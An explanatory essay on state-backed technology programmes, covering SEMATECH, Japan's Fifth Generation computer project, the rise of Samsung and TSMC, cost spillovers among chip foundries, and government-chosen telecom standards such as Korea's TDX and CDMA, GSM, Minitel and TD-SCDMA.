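Japanese firms led the world market for memory chips by the early 1980s. Flamm and Wang (2003) report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that people in Japan and the United States gave MITI's joint research project much of the credit, but they also cite a more sceptical history by Martin Fransman. The firms paid about 60 percent of the project's cost, which suggests that they would have done much of the research without MITI, though presumably without sharing it.

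Japan's success led American chipmakers to try the same approach. In 1987 a report to the Pentagon described the industry's decline as a possible threat to national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half the budget of SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium. The US National Academies put the federal total at about $850 million. Members paid 1 percent of their chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million. Only American firms could join, and SEMATECH turned away NEC even though it had a plant in the United States. For the first few years, the managers kept changing their minds about SEMATECH's purpose. They gradually put more of the money into the American companies that supplied all the members with materials and chip-making equipment.

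Economists disagree about why rivals would join a research consortium and whether they need a subsidy to do it. *High Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tests two explanations. Firms may underspend on research with large spillovers, and a consortium may commit them all to spending more. Or firms may be duplicating each other's research, and a consortium may let them do it once and share the results. If five firms would each have spent $10 million on the same tests, they can spend $10 million in total and learn as much. Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, which fits the second explanation. They concluded that the consortium did not need public money, since firms already have a good reason to save on duplicate work.

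Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found serious errors in the study. One of its main estimates was printed a hundred times too large. Of the 71 firms in the sample, only 6 belonged to SEMATECH and 12 were not chipmakers. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data. They still found that members spent somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were so wide that they put little trust in the result. They also rejected the study's conclusion about subsidies. They argued that firms that share the cost of the early steps may go on to projects none of them could have afforded alone, and that customers may gain from cheaper chips, a benefit the firms do not count.

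The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members continued the work after federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996. The firms then paid in more than they had before, so they evidently thought the work was worth the money. It is less clear whether they would have started without the subsidy, or how much the consortium contributed to the American chip industry's recovery during the 1990s. Intel's success in microprocessors, cheap Korean memory chips and Japan's long slump also helped the industry recover.

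### Japan's Fifth Generation computer

By 1980 Japanese firms made computers about as well as anybody, but had built their success largely on American ideas. MITI wanted to change that. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote in 1982 that the Fifth Generation project would "refute accusations that Japan is only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad". The project's planners expected computers in the 1990s to work mainly with knowledge, answering questions and drawing conclusions, and they wanted Japan to build the first ones.

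The Japanese planners bet on logic programming, in which a person supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In ordinary programming, the person writes out the steps that the computer must follow. Given that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a logic program can deduce that Aiko is Chie's grandparent without any instructions on how to search. Large problems need enormous numbers of such deductions, and computers of the early 1980s managed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 a second. The planners aimed to reach at least 100 million by building special machines with many processors, each working on a different part of the problem.

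In 1982 MITI set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory. He began with about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on three-year loans from the computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100. ICOT's researchers first built a machine with a single processor, then several with many processors, along with a programming language and a complete operating system.

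Japan's Fifth Generation project worked as engineering. The Boston Global Forum's *Edward Feigenbaum and Japan's Fifth Generation AI Vision*, which draws on an evaluation by two American AI researchers, gives the machines' speed as 150 million deductions a second. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised ICOT for using logic as a single basis for both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel processing.

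Shapiro (1992), who reviewed the project at its end, agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals. But its supporters had also hoped to prove that logic programming was better than other methods, with commercial products on the way, and this had not happened. ICOT had written its own demonstration programs, but Shapiro thought people who needed the programs should have written them. The software also ran only on ICOT's machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had. Several other reviewers thought the hardware had been a mistake. Ordinary computers were getting faster every year, and companies could buy them off the shelf.

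These reviews came from friends of the project. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* says the organisers expected opinions from overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work. One of them, Evan Tick, had spent a year at ICOT on a visitor's grant (Tick 1992, *ICOT Evaluation Report*). Shapiro described the meeting as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, with one speaker after another urging them to extend ICOT. The reviewers' praise is therefore weak evidence, but their admission that the project had not shown its approach to be superior is much stronger, because they had reason to say the opposite.

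Some blamed the way MITI ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project. According to the *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the ministry put basic research into a framework better suited to industrial development, with the duration, phases and milestones fixed in advance. According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, however, researchers planned each of three stages only at the end of the previous one and adjusted the budget to the results. These accounts can both be true, because ICOT could change its plans for the next machine but could hardly decide that logic was the wrong basis for artificial intelligence when the institute existed to develop that approach.

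Rules written by people turned out to be the wrong basis for AI. Today's AI comes from neural networks, which learn from examples. The idea was available in Japan at the time. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima of the public broadcaster NHK published the neocognitron, an ancestor of the networks that later learned to recognise images. But MITI would have gained little by choosing neural networks, because computers were too slow and there was too little data to train on. Its next programme, Real World Computing (1992 to 2001), did fund them, and Japan still did not take the lead.

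The project had some lasting benefits. Engineers returned to their companies with research experience and foreign contacts. MITI let ICOT give its software away, and a follow-up programme in 1993 and 1994 adapted some of it to ordinary computers. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the original plan the most valuable part, because drawing it up had brought Japan's experts together and forced them to agree on where computing was going. That seems generous, since computing went in a different direction. Treleaven is more convincing on the project's effect abroad. European companies and universities had little to do with one another before the project, and governments there responded to it by paying them to work together.

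### Was the unknown target to blame?

One explanation for these results is that joint research works best when the goal is clear from the start. The members of the VLSI project knew that they needed finer lines on silicon, and SEMATECH's members knew that Japanese factories produced fewer faulty chips. Both groups had the usual advantages of catching up, and their members could use the results in products they were already selling. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. ICOT had no leader to follow, and it had no customers who could tell it what they needed.

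ICOT had a clear technical target, a very fast reasoning machine, and it built one. Nobody knew whether such a machine would be useful, and because the programme had a fixed design, it could not find out until the end. The American armed services had faced at least as much uncertainty about circuits in the 1950s. They funded three designs while private firms worked on a fourth, and they were ready to buy whatever worked. A public programme can succeed without knowing in advance what will work, but it is then risky to put all the money into one approach.

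Artificial intelligence may also have been too hard. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, answered the Japanese with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. It spread the money over many universities and companies and had the armed forces as a ready customer, but it too fell far short of its main goals. Private investors did no better with Symbolics and other American firms, which sold special computers for AI until ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them in the late 1980s. Others made the same mistake as MITI, and a better-run ICOT would probably have failed as well.

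Evidence from more programmes does not support a simple rule either. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied many Japanese research consortia by counting the members' patents before, during and after each one. They found that consortia did best when they focused on basic research, where the target is usually least clear. However, patents do not measure commercial success, and ICOT would also look better if judged by them. A clear target was also not enough to keep Japan in front once it had caught up. *A Historical Comparative Study on Government-Funded R&D Projects* (Yasunaga and Manabe, 2003) compares the VLSI project with two more joint chip projects, in the 1990s and the 2000s. Japan's share of world chip sales kept falling during those decades, from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019.

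The three programmes in the table also differed in who paid. The chip firms put in half the money or more, and could judge from their own factories whether they were getting anything for it. The computer manufacturers lent engineers to ICOT but risked very little money. If MITI had asked them for half, they might have refused, or insisted on software that ran on the machines they sold. Either way, the ministry would have learned something in 1982 that it otherwise learned ten years later. But the same demand would have ended a good deal of basic research that no single company had reason to fund.

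## How Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acquired chip technology

Japanese chipmakers were ready for the VLSI project in 1976 because they had spent more than twenty years learning to make American inventions. South Korea and Taiwan started later and from much further behind. All three countries eventually had firms at the technology frontier, and all three governments helped obtain technology from abroad and paid firms to use it.

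### Japan's control of foreign licences

In the 1950s, a Japanese company needed approval from MITI, the trade ministry, to license a foreign patent. According to Goldberg and colleagues, as firms began to make semiconductors, MITI chose which ones could buy a licence, and the government guaranteed the payments on approved deals. Japan was emerging from two decades of isolation, and the guarantee gave some credibility to unknown firms with few foreign contacts and little experience of international contracts. MITI also strengthened their bargaining position, because a patent owner had to deal with one ministry instead of several competing buyers. In 40 percent of the cases that firms submitted, MITI forced changes that favoured the Japanese side.

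Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was better at negotiating with foreign firms than at judging Japanese ones. The company that became Sony signed a license for AT&T's transistor patents in 1953, then waited months for approval because MITI doubted that such a small firm could make transistors. MITI did better when it could bargain with access to the Japanese market. Texas Instruments wanted to build its own factory in Japan in the 1960s, and MITI held out until 1968, by which time the company had agreed to license its patents to Japanese rivals and to begin through a joint venture with Sony.

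MITI decided who could buy technology and on what terms, while the firms found the technology, chose the products and ran the factories. AT&T was willing to license its patents anyway, so the ministry probably did more to lower the price of foreign technology than to make it available. MITI began to relax its control of licences in 1968, and Japan opened chipmaking to foreign investors in the mid-1970s. After that, MITI helped mainly by funding research.

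### South Korea's conglomerates

South Korea made chips a priority in its five-year plan for 1977 to 1981. Its income per person was then $459, about the same as Guatemala's, and its electronics industry did little more than assemble products. The government built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, protected the home market and set up a public laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI did some basic research itself, coordinated research by the chaebol, the large family-controlled conglomerates, and pushed them towards products that needed more design work.

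According to Goldberg and colleagues, the state paid for most Korean research on chips through the 1980s. But the conglomerates also bought a lot of know-how abroad. Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. All three also acquired companies in the United States, which gave them engineers and access to the American market.

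Samsung bought a stake in a small Korean chipmaker in 1974. In 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to make memory chips, a business that Japanese firms were taking over. Memory suited a latecomer with money because the chips are standard products and customers readily switch to a cheaper supplier. Samsung licensed a design from Micron, a small American firm that needed cash, and hired Korean-American engineers in California. Samsung had working chips by the end of the year. Then prices collapsed, and it lost money on memory for several years.

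A firm that made only chips would probably have closed, but Samsung could cover its chip losses with money from its other businesses. It had also long had access to the cheap credit that the Korean government steered towards favoured industries. Its prospects improved after 1986, when Japan promised the United States that Japanese firms would stop selling chips below cost, which raised prices across the market. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

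Samsung chose to make memory chips within the industry the government had selected, and it took most of the commercial risk. Public support continued, and from 1986 the state partly funded a project in which ETRI and the three conglomerates jointly developed a more advanced memory chip. During the 1990s the firms' own research budgets outgrew the public ones, and the state became much less important. The heavy industry drive that Lane studied had ended four years before Samsung's decision, so the gains measured there are little guide to how much the state contributed to memory chips.

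### Taiwan's public laboratory

Taiwan had few companies that could have survived such losses. In the early 1970s its chip industry consisted of foreign-owned assembly plants and one small transistor maker, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. The government therefore did much more of the work itself. In 1973 the economics minister, Y.S. Sun, set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). The next year Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA, formed an advisory committee of Taiwanese researchers and executives in the United States. The Stockholm think tank ISDP (2025) notes that the committee's members provided professional contacts as well as expertise.

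Taiwan's government sent a licensing proposal to 14 American chip companies, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. RCA offered the best terms, for a fee of $3.5 million. Its process was obsolete but thoroughly tested. The process used CMOS, a type of circuit that then had about a tenth of the market and later became the standard because it needs little power. RCA trained 37 Taiwanese engineers in everything from circuit design to cost accounting. One of them, Robert Tsao, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that he stayed only two months but took home a complete set of rules for planning and managing production.

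ITRI opened a pilot plant in 1977. RCA had guaranteed that at least 17 percent of the plant's chips would work. Within six months 70 percent did, compared with 50 percent in RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. By 1978 the plant was making more than a million chips a year, mainly for electronic watches.

ITRI's high yield showed that it could manufacture well, but its technology was old. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, recalled that RCA was not a leading chipmaker and that Taiwan then fell further behind Intel and Texas Instruments. ITRI was a laboratory without large sales, so it could not learn from production as fast as those companies did.

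Taiwan's government hoped that private firms would take over the technology, but the firms considered it too risky, so in 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and took 44 percent of the shares. UMC began with 31 of ITRI's staff and much of its equipment. ITRI also helped design UMC's factory and found its first customer, a local watchmaker. Tsao later became UMC's chairman.

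### How TSMC began

Around 1984 Taiwan's premier asked Chang, who had run Texas Instruments' worldwide chip business, to lead ITRI. When he arrived in 1985, three chip design companies were asking the institute to build factories for them, at a total cost of more than $100 million. Chang proposed a foundry, a single factory that would make chips designed by other companies.

Most chipmakers at the time designed, made and sold their own products. Some also made chips for others when they had spare capacity, but a small design company that used them had to show its designs to a competitor and wait whenever the factory was busy. TSMC offered an alternative by holding strictly to the principle of never competing with its customers, according to a history of its founding by the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson (2017). The idea of a foundry, a company that only manufactures chips for others, was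 already familiar, but few people in the industry thought it could make money. It suited Taiwan partly because the island owned few patents. Chang later explained that most patent disputes were about circuit design, so a company that only manufactured was less exposed to them.

The chip business was in a slump, and investors were hard to find. Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026) puts TSMC's founding capital at $145 million. The state held 48.3 percent, or about $70 million, and the Dutch electronics company Philips held 27.6 percent, or about $40 million. Most of the rest came from Taiwanese investors, some of whom joined only after officials pressed them. The National Academies put the state's share at 40 percent and Philips's at 26.6 percent, but their figures leave 14 percent unaccounted for.

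The state also gave TSMC its first factory. In 1987 the company took over ITRI's second, more advanced pilot plant, along with about 130 of the institute's staff. Tsao, who ran TSMC's main local rival and had reason to exaggerate, said the plant had cost $100 million, and that TSMC paid $2 million to rent it and received $7 million to cover the rent. Even if he exaggerated, the plant was clearly a large subsidy that does not appear in the shareholding. TSMC did pay for some later help. Its *Important Contracts* includes a 1990 licence for which it owed ITRI NT$129.4 million, about $5 million, plus a royalty on some sales.

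Besides investing in TSMC, Philips licensed a manufacturing process to it and bought its chips when other demand was uncertain. Philips's agreements to share patents with other large companies also protected TSMC from lawsuits. Its orders drew the attention of Intel and Texas Instruments, which later became customers. Some customers had to share their technology with TSMC before it could make their chips, and the variety of orders broadened its experience.

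The government decided that Taiwan should make chips, recruited Chang and took much of the early risk. Chang and his managers, many of them from Texas Instruments, built and ran the business. Public support became harder to justify as they succeeded. In 1994 Taiwan's legislature halved ITRI's budget after critics complained that it was helping companies that no longer needed it. TSMC made a profit of NT$19.4 billion on sales of NT$39.4 billion in 1996. According to TSMC, the board its shareholders then elected still included two representatives of the state's Development Fund and three from Philips.

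The two founding shareholders gradually sold most of their holdings. In one sale they raised $1.3 billion for 3.1 percent of the company, according to FinanceAsia. That was about nine times TSMC's founding capital. The state fund held 6.38 percent according to TSMC's *2018 Annual Report*. Around then, about thirty years after its founding, TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing technology. The state can therefore take much of the credit for creating the company and helping it catch up, but much less for its eventual lead.

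Taiwan had less success when it applied a similar method to biotechnology. In 1982 the government made the field a priority on the advice of a panel that included foreign experts, much as it had with chips. Thirty years later the results were modest, and the National Academies doubt that they justified the investment. A speaker at a National Academies meeting gave Taiwanese entrepreneurs most of the credit for the success in chips, though he thought government policy had also contributed substantially.

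### How much chipmakers learn from each other

These histories show that firms learned from foreigners, but not how much this reduced their costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimated the effect with later data, from 2004 to 2019. The data come from the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade association that asks chip design companies every quarter what they paid foundries for wafers, the silicon discs on which these factories make chips. The 17,089 responses cover about a fifth of the wafers that such companies ordered worldwide. They give each order's price, quantity and technical details, and the foundry's country but not its name. The study therefore treats each country as one producer, which is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for countries with several large foundries.

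Foundries do not publish what each wafer costs them, so the study infers costs from prices. It first estimates how readily customers switch suppliers when prices change, which determines how far above cost a foundry can profitably charge. It also assumes that foundries may accept a lower profit today to gain experience that will cut their costs later. The inferred costs depend on wages, the quality of the product and experience. For each technology, experience is approximately

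H = own output + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same technology

where output means everything produced so far. Unit cost is proportional to H^(−0.36), so each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 22 percent. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| What counts as experience | Fall in cost per doubling | 95 percent confidence interval |
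|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The estimate rises because latecomers' prices start lower and fall more slowly. For one generation of chips, prices in Taiwan and Japan started high and fell quickly, while China entered later at a much lower price that fell slowly. If foundries learned only from their own production, China's slow price decline would suggest that experience hardly matters. But if China had already benefited from what the leaders had learned, that would explain both its low starting price and the slow decline. Other latecomers' prices followed the same pattern.

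Spillovers greatly reduce an entrant's cost disadvantage. Suppose a leader has made 100,000 wafers with a new technology, and an otherwise identical entrant is about to make its first. With the estimated spillovers, the entrant starts as if it had already made 14,000 wafers, and its unit cost is about twice the leader's. Without spillovers, the same formula gives a unit cost more than sixty times the leader's. A subsidy might cover the smaller gap for a few years, but probably not the larger one.

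Learning by doing explains only part of these spillovers. Foundries also benefit when their suppliers develop better machines, when they hire engineers from abroad, and when customers bring them designs and methods developed with other foundries. The study cannot separate these channels. It also cannot rule out that governments subsidised new producers especially heavily at the start, which would make their early costs look lower. Its data begin long after Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had entered the industry, and exclude memory chips. An earlier study by Irwin and Klenow covered memory chips and found that costs fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

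Large spillovers across borders weaken the usual case for a national subsidy, because foreign competitors get part of the benefit. But every country also gains from learning that others have paid for. The same study finds that Taiwan's prices would typically have been 9 percent higher if its foundries had ignored the future value of experience, the largest difference for any producer. TSMC therefore probably paid for much of its own learning by accepting lower profits, without needing the state to do so.

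### Brazil protected its market but restricted foreign technology

When Brazil reserved its microcomputer market for domestic producers, it restricted licences and joint ventures as well as imports, because officials wanted to end the country's dependence on foreign technology. Many local firms copied American computers by taking them apart to see how they worked. In 1987 the government refused to let several of these firms license Microsoft's operating system because a Brazilian company already had a similar one. The United States responded by threatening trade sanctions.

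Korean firms could license foreign designs and buy American companies, while Brazilian computer makers often had to reinvent products already on sale elsewhere. Both countries protected their home markets, so protection alone cannot explain why the Brazilian firms never caught up.

Comparing South Korea with Brazil does not isolate the effect of technology transfer. Korean chipmakers sold most of their output abroad and had to match world prices, whereas Brazilian computer makers sold mainly to customers who had little choice. Brazil was also trying to build computers rather than chips, and it went through a debt crisis and very high inflation in the 1980s. Its experience fits the view that latecomers need foreign technology, but South Korea's exports and more stable economy may have mattered as much.

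### How much depended on American help

Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. This is partly because Americans invented the integrated circuit, so any other country had to learn from them or repeat their work. The Americans' willingness to teach other countries is harder to explain.

American firms shared chip technology with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan partly for political reasons. All three were American allies in the Cold War, and American antitrust policy had made important patents easier to license. The firms also had commercial reasons. RCA could earn money from a process it no longer needed, Micron was short of cash, and American design companies wanted someone to make their chips. Japanese firms shared much less with South Korean ones because they expected them to become competitors.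 The Soviet Union, which could not buy the technology openly, put great effort into copying American chips but stayed years behind.

Goldberg and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the three Asian economies could have done as well without this access. That seems right, but access was not enough. The Philippines was also an American ally, and American companies opened chip assembly plants there in the 1970s, yet it never developed a major chip manufacturer of its own. Taiwan had a university semiconductor laboratory while its industry still only assembled chips, and its government built a working factory before any private firm was willing to. South Korea had conglomerates that could lose money for years while they learned to make chips.

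American help also had limits. Texas Instruments declined to license its technology to Taiwan in the 1970s, and RCA's process was out of date when ITRI bought it. TSMC and Samsung had to close most of the remaining gap through their own research and production, but they could buy the best machines and sell to the most demanding customers. China, whose chip programmes used many of the same policies, has had much less reliable access to those machines and customers.

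## State buyers and technical standards in telecom

China did much better in telecom equipment than in chips, partly because the state controlled the customers. Until the 1980s the telephone company in most countries was a government department or a state monopoly, and it bought nearly all the country's exchanges, cables and radio equipment. Even private mobile operators needed a licence and radio spectrum, and a government could make both conditional on using a particular technical standard. Officials also had to approve equipment before anyone could connect it to the network.

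Phones and networks have to work together, so a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Wider adoption also lets manufacturers spread the cost of a design over more sales. A government that chooses a standard early and well can give its manufacturers a lead that lasts for years. If other countries choose a different standard, its manufacturers can sell their products only at home.

### South Korea's telephone exchange

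In South Korea, 619,000 people were on the official waiting list for a telephone in 1980. Choo and Kang, in *South Korea*, put the black-market premium for a connection at about 1.8 million won ($3,000), or ten months' average wages. The country had to import its exchanges, the machines that connect calls, and was short of foreign currency. The government made telephone users pay for expanding the network by raising the price of a local call from 8 to 20 won and requiring every new subscriber to buy a 200,000-won bond from the state telephone company, later called Korea Telecom.

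Korea Telecom's orders also gave the government a way to obtain know-how. Foreign suppliers that wanted to sell telephone exchanges generally had to work with a Korean firm. The Belgian subsidiary of the American company ITT worked with a manufacturer that became part of Samsung, and AT&T worked with Goldstar. ETRI, a public laboratory, developed a Korean exchange called the TDX. According to Mani's *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (2005), its original design came from the Swedish company Ericsson.

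Korea Telecom paid for all the research, which cost about $214 million over two decades. It also specified what the telephone exchange had to do and tested the results. ETRI designed the overall system, while Samsung, Goldstar, Daewoo and Hanwha designed parts and shared the production almost equally. Each firm therefore had a reason to take part, but not much reason to undercut the others. Korea Telecom even set up a company to stop them from competing on price abroad.

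The first TDX exchanges went to rural areas, which did not need large ones. The four firms made 24,000 lines in 1985 and 1.67 million in 1991, by which time ETRI had a version that could serve 100,000 subscribers. ETRI staff told Mani that imported components fell from about half of the total to 5 percent. Choo and Kang report that foreign suppliers cut the prices of their large exchanges before Korea could make its own. The average price per line fell from $491 in 1989 to $237 in 1993.

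The 1.47 million lines that the four firms made in 1993 would have cost $374 million more at the 1989 price. If the Korean exchange caused three-fifths of the price fall, that year's savings alone would have covered all the research spending. This calculation is rough, because the price peaked in 1989, cheaper chips were lowering the price of exchanges everywhere, and Korea exported some of the lines. But it is a better test than Mani's, which divides sales by research spending to get a ratio of 47 to 1, because sales figures don't subtract the cost of making the exchanges.

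By the end of 2003, the TDX family of digital exchanges made up 57 percent of the lines in Korea Telecom's network. Its manufacturers exported 3.7 million lines, worth $709 million, in the seven years from 1991. The TDX succeeded in catching up with foreign companies, which had been selling digital exchanges for years. Other countries can no longer easily copy the method. An agreement published by the US government's Trade Compliance Center bars the Korean state buyers it covers from asking foreign bidders for local content or technology transfer. In 1996 Korea promised not to require or encourage Korea Telecom to demand technology in return for contracts.

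### South Korea's bet on CDMA

For mobile phones, Korea chose code division (CDMA), a technology that no operator had yet used commercially. The American company Qualcomm had developed a CDMA system for these phones. Most of the first digital networks used time division (TDMA), in which several phones take turns on the same frequency. With CDMA, phones transmit at the same time, and the network separates them by giving each its own code.

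ETRI first planned to use time division, but switched to CDMA because European and American firms had nearly finished their own time-division systems, and Korea would again have depended on foreign technology. According to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, CDMA also promised three times the capacity. Korean manufacturers preferred GSM, the European standard, which was already close to commercial service, and ETRI's researchers at first spent more time persuading people than doing research.

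The deal with Qualcomm in 1991 suited both sides. Lee (2005) explains in *Making a Technological Catch-up* that Qualcomm was a small company that needed money and engineers who could turn its invention into a working network. Experience with the TDX helped too. According to ETRI (2015), Qualcomm wanted a new kind of exchange for the mobile network in 1993, but ETRI insisted on adapting the TDX, which was already in use across the country. ETRI then began the detailed design without waiting for Qualcomm's blueprints.

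The government was divided as well. The commerce ministry wanted the second mobile operator to use time division, while the communications ministry shortened the CDMA timetable by two years. The communications ministry won, and CDMA became the national standard in May 1994. Service began in January 1996. ETRI calls it the world's first commercial CDMA service, though Qualcomm dates the first to 1995. Korea had more than 80 percent of the world's CDMA subscribers when its own total was about 4 million, according to RCR Wireless' *CDMA Faithfuls Talk Future Technologies*.

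The mandate gave Samsung and LG (formerly Goldstar) a large home market for a product that foreign competitors were not yet making in quantity. Korean exports of CDMA phones and network equipment grew from $662 million in 1998 to $3.5 billion in 2002. In 2003 the two firms sold 15 percent of the world's mobile phones, including GSM models. Some of this growth would have happened without the mandate, since both were already large electronics companies and experienced exporters. But they had entered the phone business far behind Motorola and Nokia, and it seems unlikely that they would have gained such an early lead in a standard that Europe already controlled.

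The research was cheap for what it achieved. A ministry official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Recognized for Achievements at Global ICT Conference* put total spending by the government and firms at over 100 billion won, about $125 million at the time. That may be too low, because Mani reports that Samsung alone spent more than $200 million. Korean manufacturers also had to pay Qualcomm 5.25 percent of the price of each handset. Mani's estimates of these royalties total just over $1 billion for 1998 to 2002.

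Korea could not repeat this success with the next generation, 3G. International standards bodies did not adopt the system that ETRI had worked on for three years, and in February 1999 the ministry stopped supporting its development, according to ETRI's *Ushering in the Third Generation*. The ministry then asked that at least one operator use the American successor to CDMA, which would have helped Korean manufacturers. All three incumbent operators instead applied to use W-CDMA, the system favoured in Europe and Japan. They said their customers wanted to use their phones abroad, though RCR Wireless (2001) suggested that royalties also played a part. W-CDMA also uses code division, so ETRI had been right to choose that technology, even though most of the world did not adopt Korea's version of it.

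### Why GSM spread and other standards did not

| Standard | What public bodies required or offered | Who gained most | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitel, France, 1982–2012 | Free terminals on the state telephone company's network | French terminal makers and online services | Almost none |
| GSM, Europe, from 1991 | Reserved spectrum and a joint commitment by operators | Ericsson and Nokia | Nearly worldwide |
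| CDMA, South Korea, from 1996 | A single national digital standard | Samsung, LG and Qualcomm | The Americas and parts of Asia |
| TD-SCDMA, China, from 2009 | The largest operator had to build it | Datang, ZTE and Huawei | Almost none |

GSM began in 1982, when Europe's postal and telephone administrations set up a group to design a common mobile system. The group tested eight competing proposals in Paris in 1986. France and Germany had supported a design from their own manufacturers, but most countries preferred a simpler approach backed by the Nordic countries, and the French and German governments gave way. In 1987 operators from 13 countries promised to build GSM networks, and the European Community reserved spectrum for them. Manufacturers therefore knew, before they had a product to sell, that they would have customers across Europe.

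By March 2004 GSM had 1,047 million subscribers and CDMA had 199 million, according to figures Mani cites. Ericsson became the leading supplier of GSM networks, and Nokia sold a third of the world's mobile phones in 2003. Siemens and Alcatel could use the same standard, and they had larger home markets and close ties to their governments, but they did less well. Nokia now owns what remains of their mobile network businesses. GSM therefore helps explain why European firms led the industry, but not why those firms were Finnish and Swedish.

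Ericsson and Nokia probably got their advantage from an earlier standard. The Nordic telephone administrations published an open specification for an analogue mobile network, which went into service in 1981, and bought equipment from several competing suppliers. This gave the two companies early experience in one of the world's largest mobile markets. The administrations deserve some credit for that, although they did not set out to create national champions, and foreign firms could compete for the orders.

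Compulsory standards can also keep out better technology. American regulators let mobile operators choose their own digital system, which left the country with several incompatible networks but allowed Qualcomm to find customers for its CDMA technology. A European operator that wanted CDMA in the early 1990s could not have used it in the spectrum reserved for GSM. Europe gained scale by settling on GSM early, and adopted a form of CDMA for 3G after others had shown that it worked.

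France chose a purely national system, Minitel, a small screen and keyboard connected to the telephone line. From 1982 the state telephone company gave the terminals away, initially to replace printed directories, and charged for online services through the phone bill. About 25 million people eventually used it for banking, train tickets and messages, at a time when few households elsewhere were online. Britain's earlier Prestel system, whose customers had to pay for the equipment, never reached 100,000 subscribers. Free terminals solved the problem of getting users and services to join at the same time. But Minitel depended on a single telephone company to distribute the terminals and collect the money, and foreign companies were seldom willing to do both. The World Wide Web later offered more on ordinary computers, and France Télécom closed Minitel in 2012.

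China developed its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, mainly through the state-owned company Datang with help from Siemens. The International Telecommunication Union accepted it as one of several world standards in 2000. China waited until January 2009 to issue 3G licences, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service, partly because TD-SCDMA was not ready. The government assigned the standard to China Mobile, the largest operator, and let the two smaller operators use the American and European systems. Chinese manufacturers won most of China Mobile's orders, but hardly any foreign operator wanted the technology. Its main benefit came later, when Chinese engineers helped to put a related method into the global 4G standard. Operators in Japan and India adopted that method.

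The cases differ most clearly in who had promised to buy. Operators in many countries had committed to GSM, while the other three standards each began with customers in one country. Korea partly avoided relying on one country's customers because some American operators were also adopting CDMA. A large home market was evidently not enough, since China had more potential customers than Europe.

### Huawei before the state favoured it

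In the 1980s China let foreign companies sell exchanges if they shared technology, usually through joint ventures. Lee finds that local firms, not the joint ventures, produced the successful Chinese designs. They did so after hiring engineers who had worked with the foreign equipment and seeing how others adapted it to Chinese networks. An army research centre, a company belonging to the telecom ministry and a state factory developed the first successful large Chinese exchange, the HJD-04. The government later set up a company, Great Dragon, to make it.

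Two of Great Dragon's main Chinese competitors also had state parents. Datang came out of the telecom ministry's research academy, and ZTE began in 1985 as a venture of state aerospace enterprises. Huawei had no state parent; Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded it in Shenzhen in 1987 to sell small imported exchanges, and it soon began to design its own. It sold them first in small towns and rural areas, which foreign suppliers had neglected. Liu (2007) concludes in *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* that Chinese firms' main incentive to develop their own products depended on how well foreign equipment suited the Chinese market.

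State support for Huawei increased from about 1996. The government put tariffs on imported exchanges and stopped arranging foreign loans to buy them. From 1997 the telecom ministry held yearly conferences where it urged local telephone administrations to buy Chinese equipment if the quality and price were suitable, and Huawei received very large orders. Suppliers based in China, including joint ventures, had 63.1 percent of the market in 1995 and 94.9 percent in 1997. Those figures are weak evidence of Huawei's own gains, because the joint ventures also benefited from the tariffs. Lee reports that the share of purely Chinese firms grew quickly from 1998.

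Huawei also gave its customers a reason to favour it by forming joint ventures in the 1990s with local telephone administrations, which then shared in the profit from the equipment they ordered. This helped a young company without political backing win business, but it is also an example of the conflicts of interest that come with state buyers.

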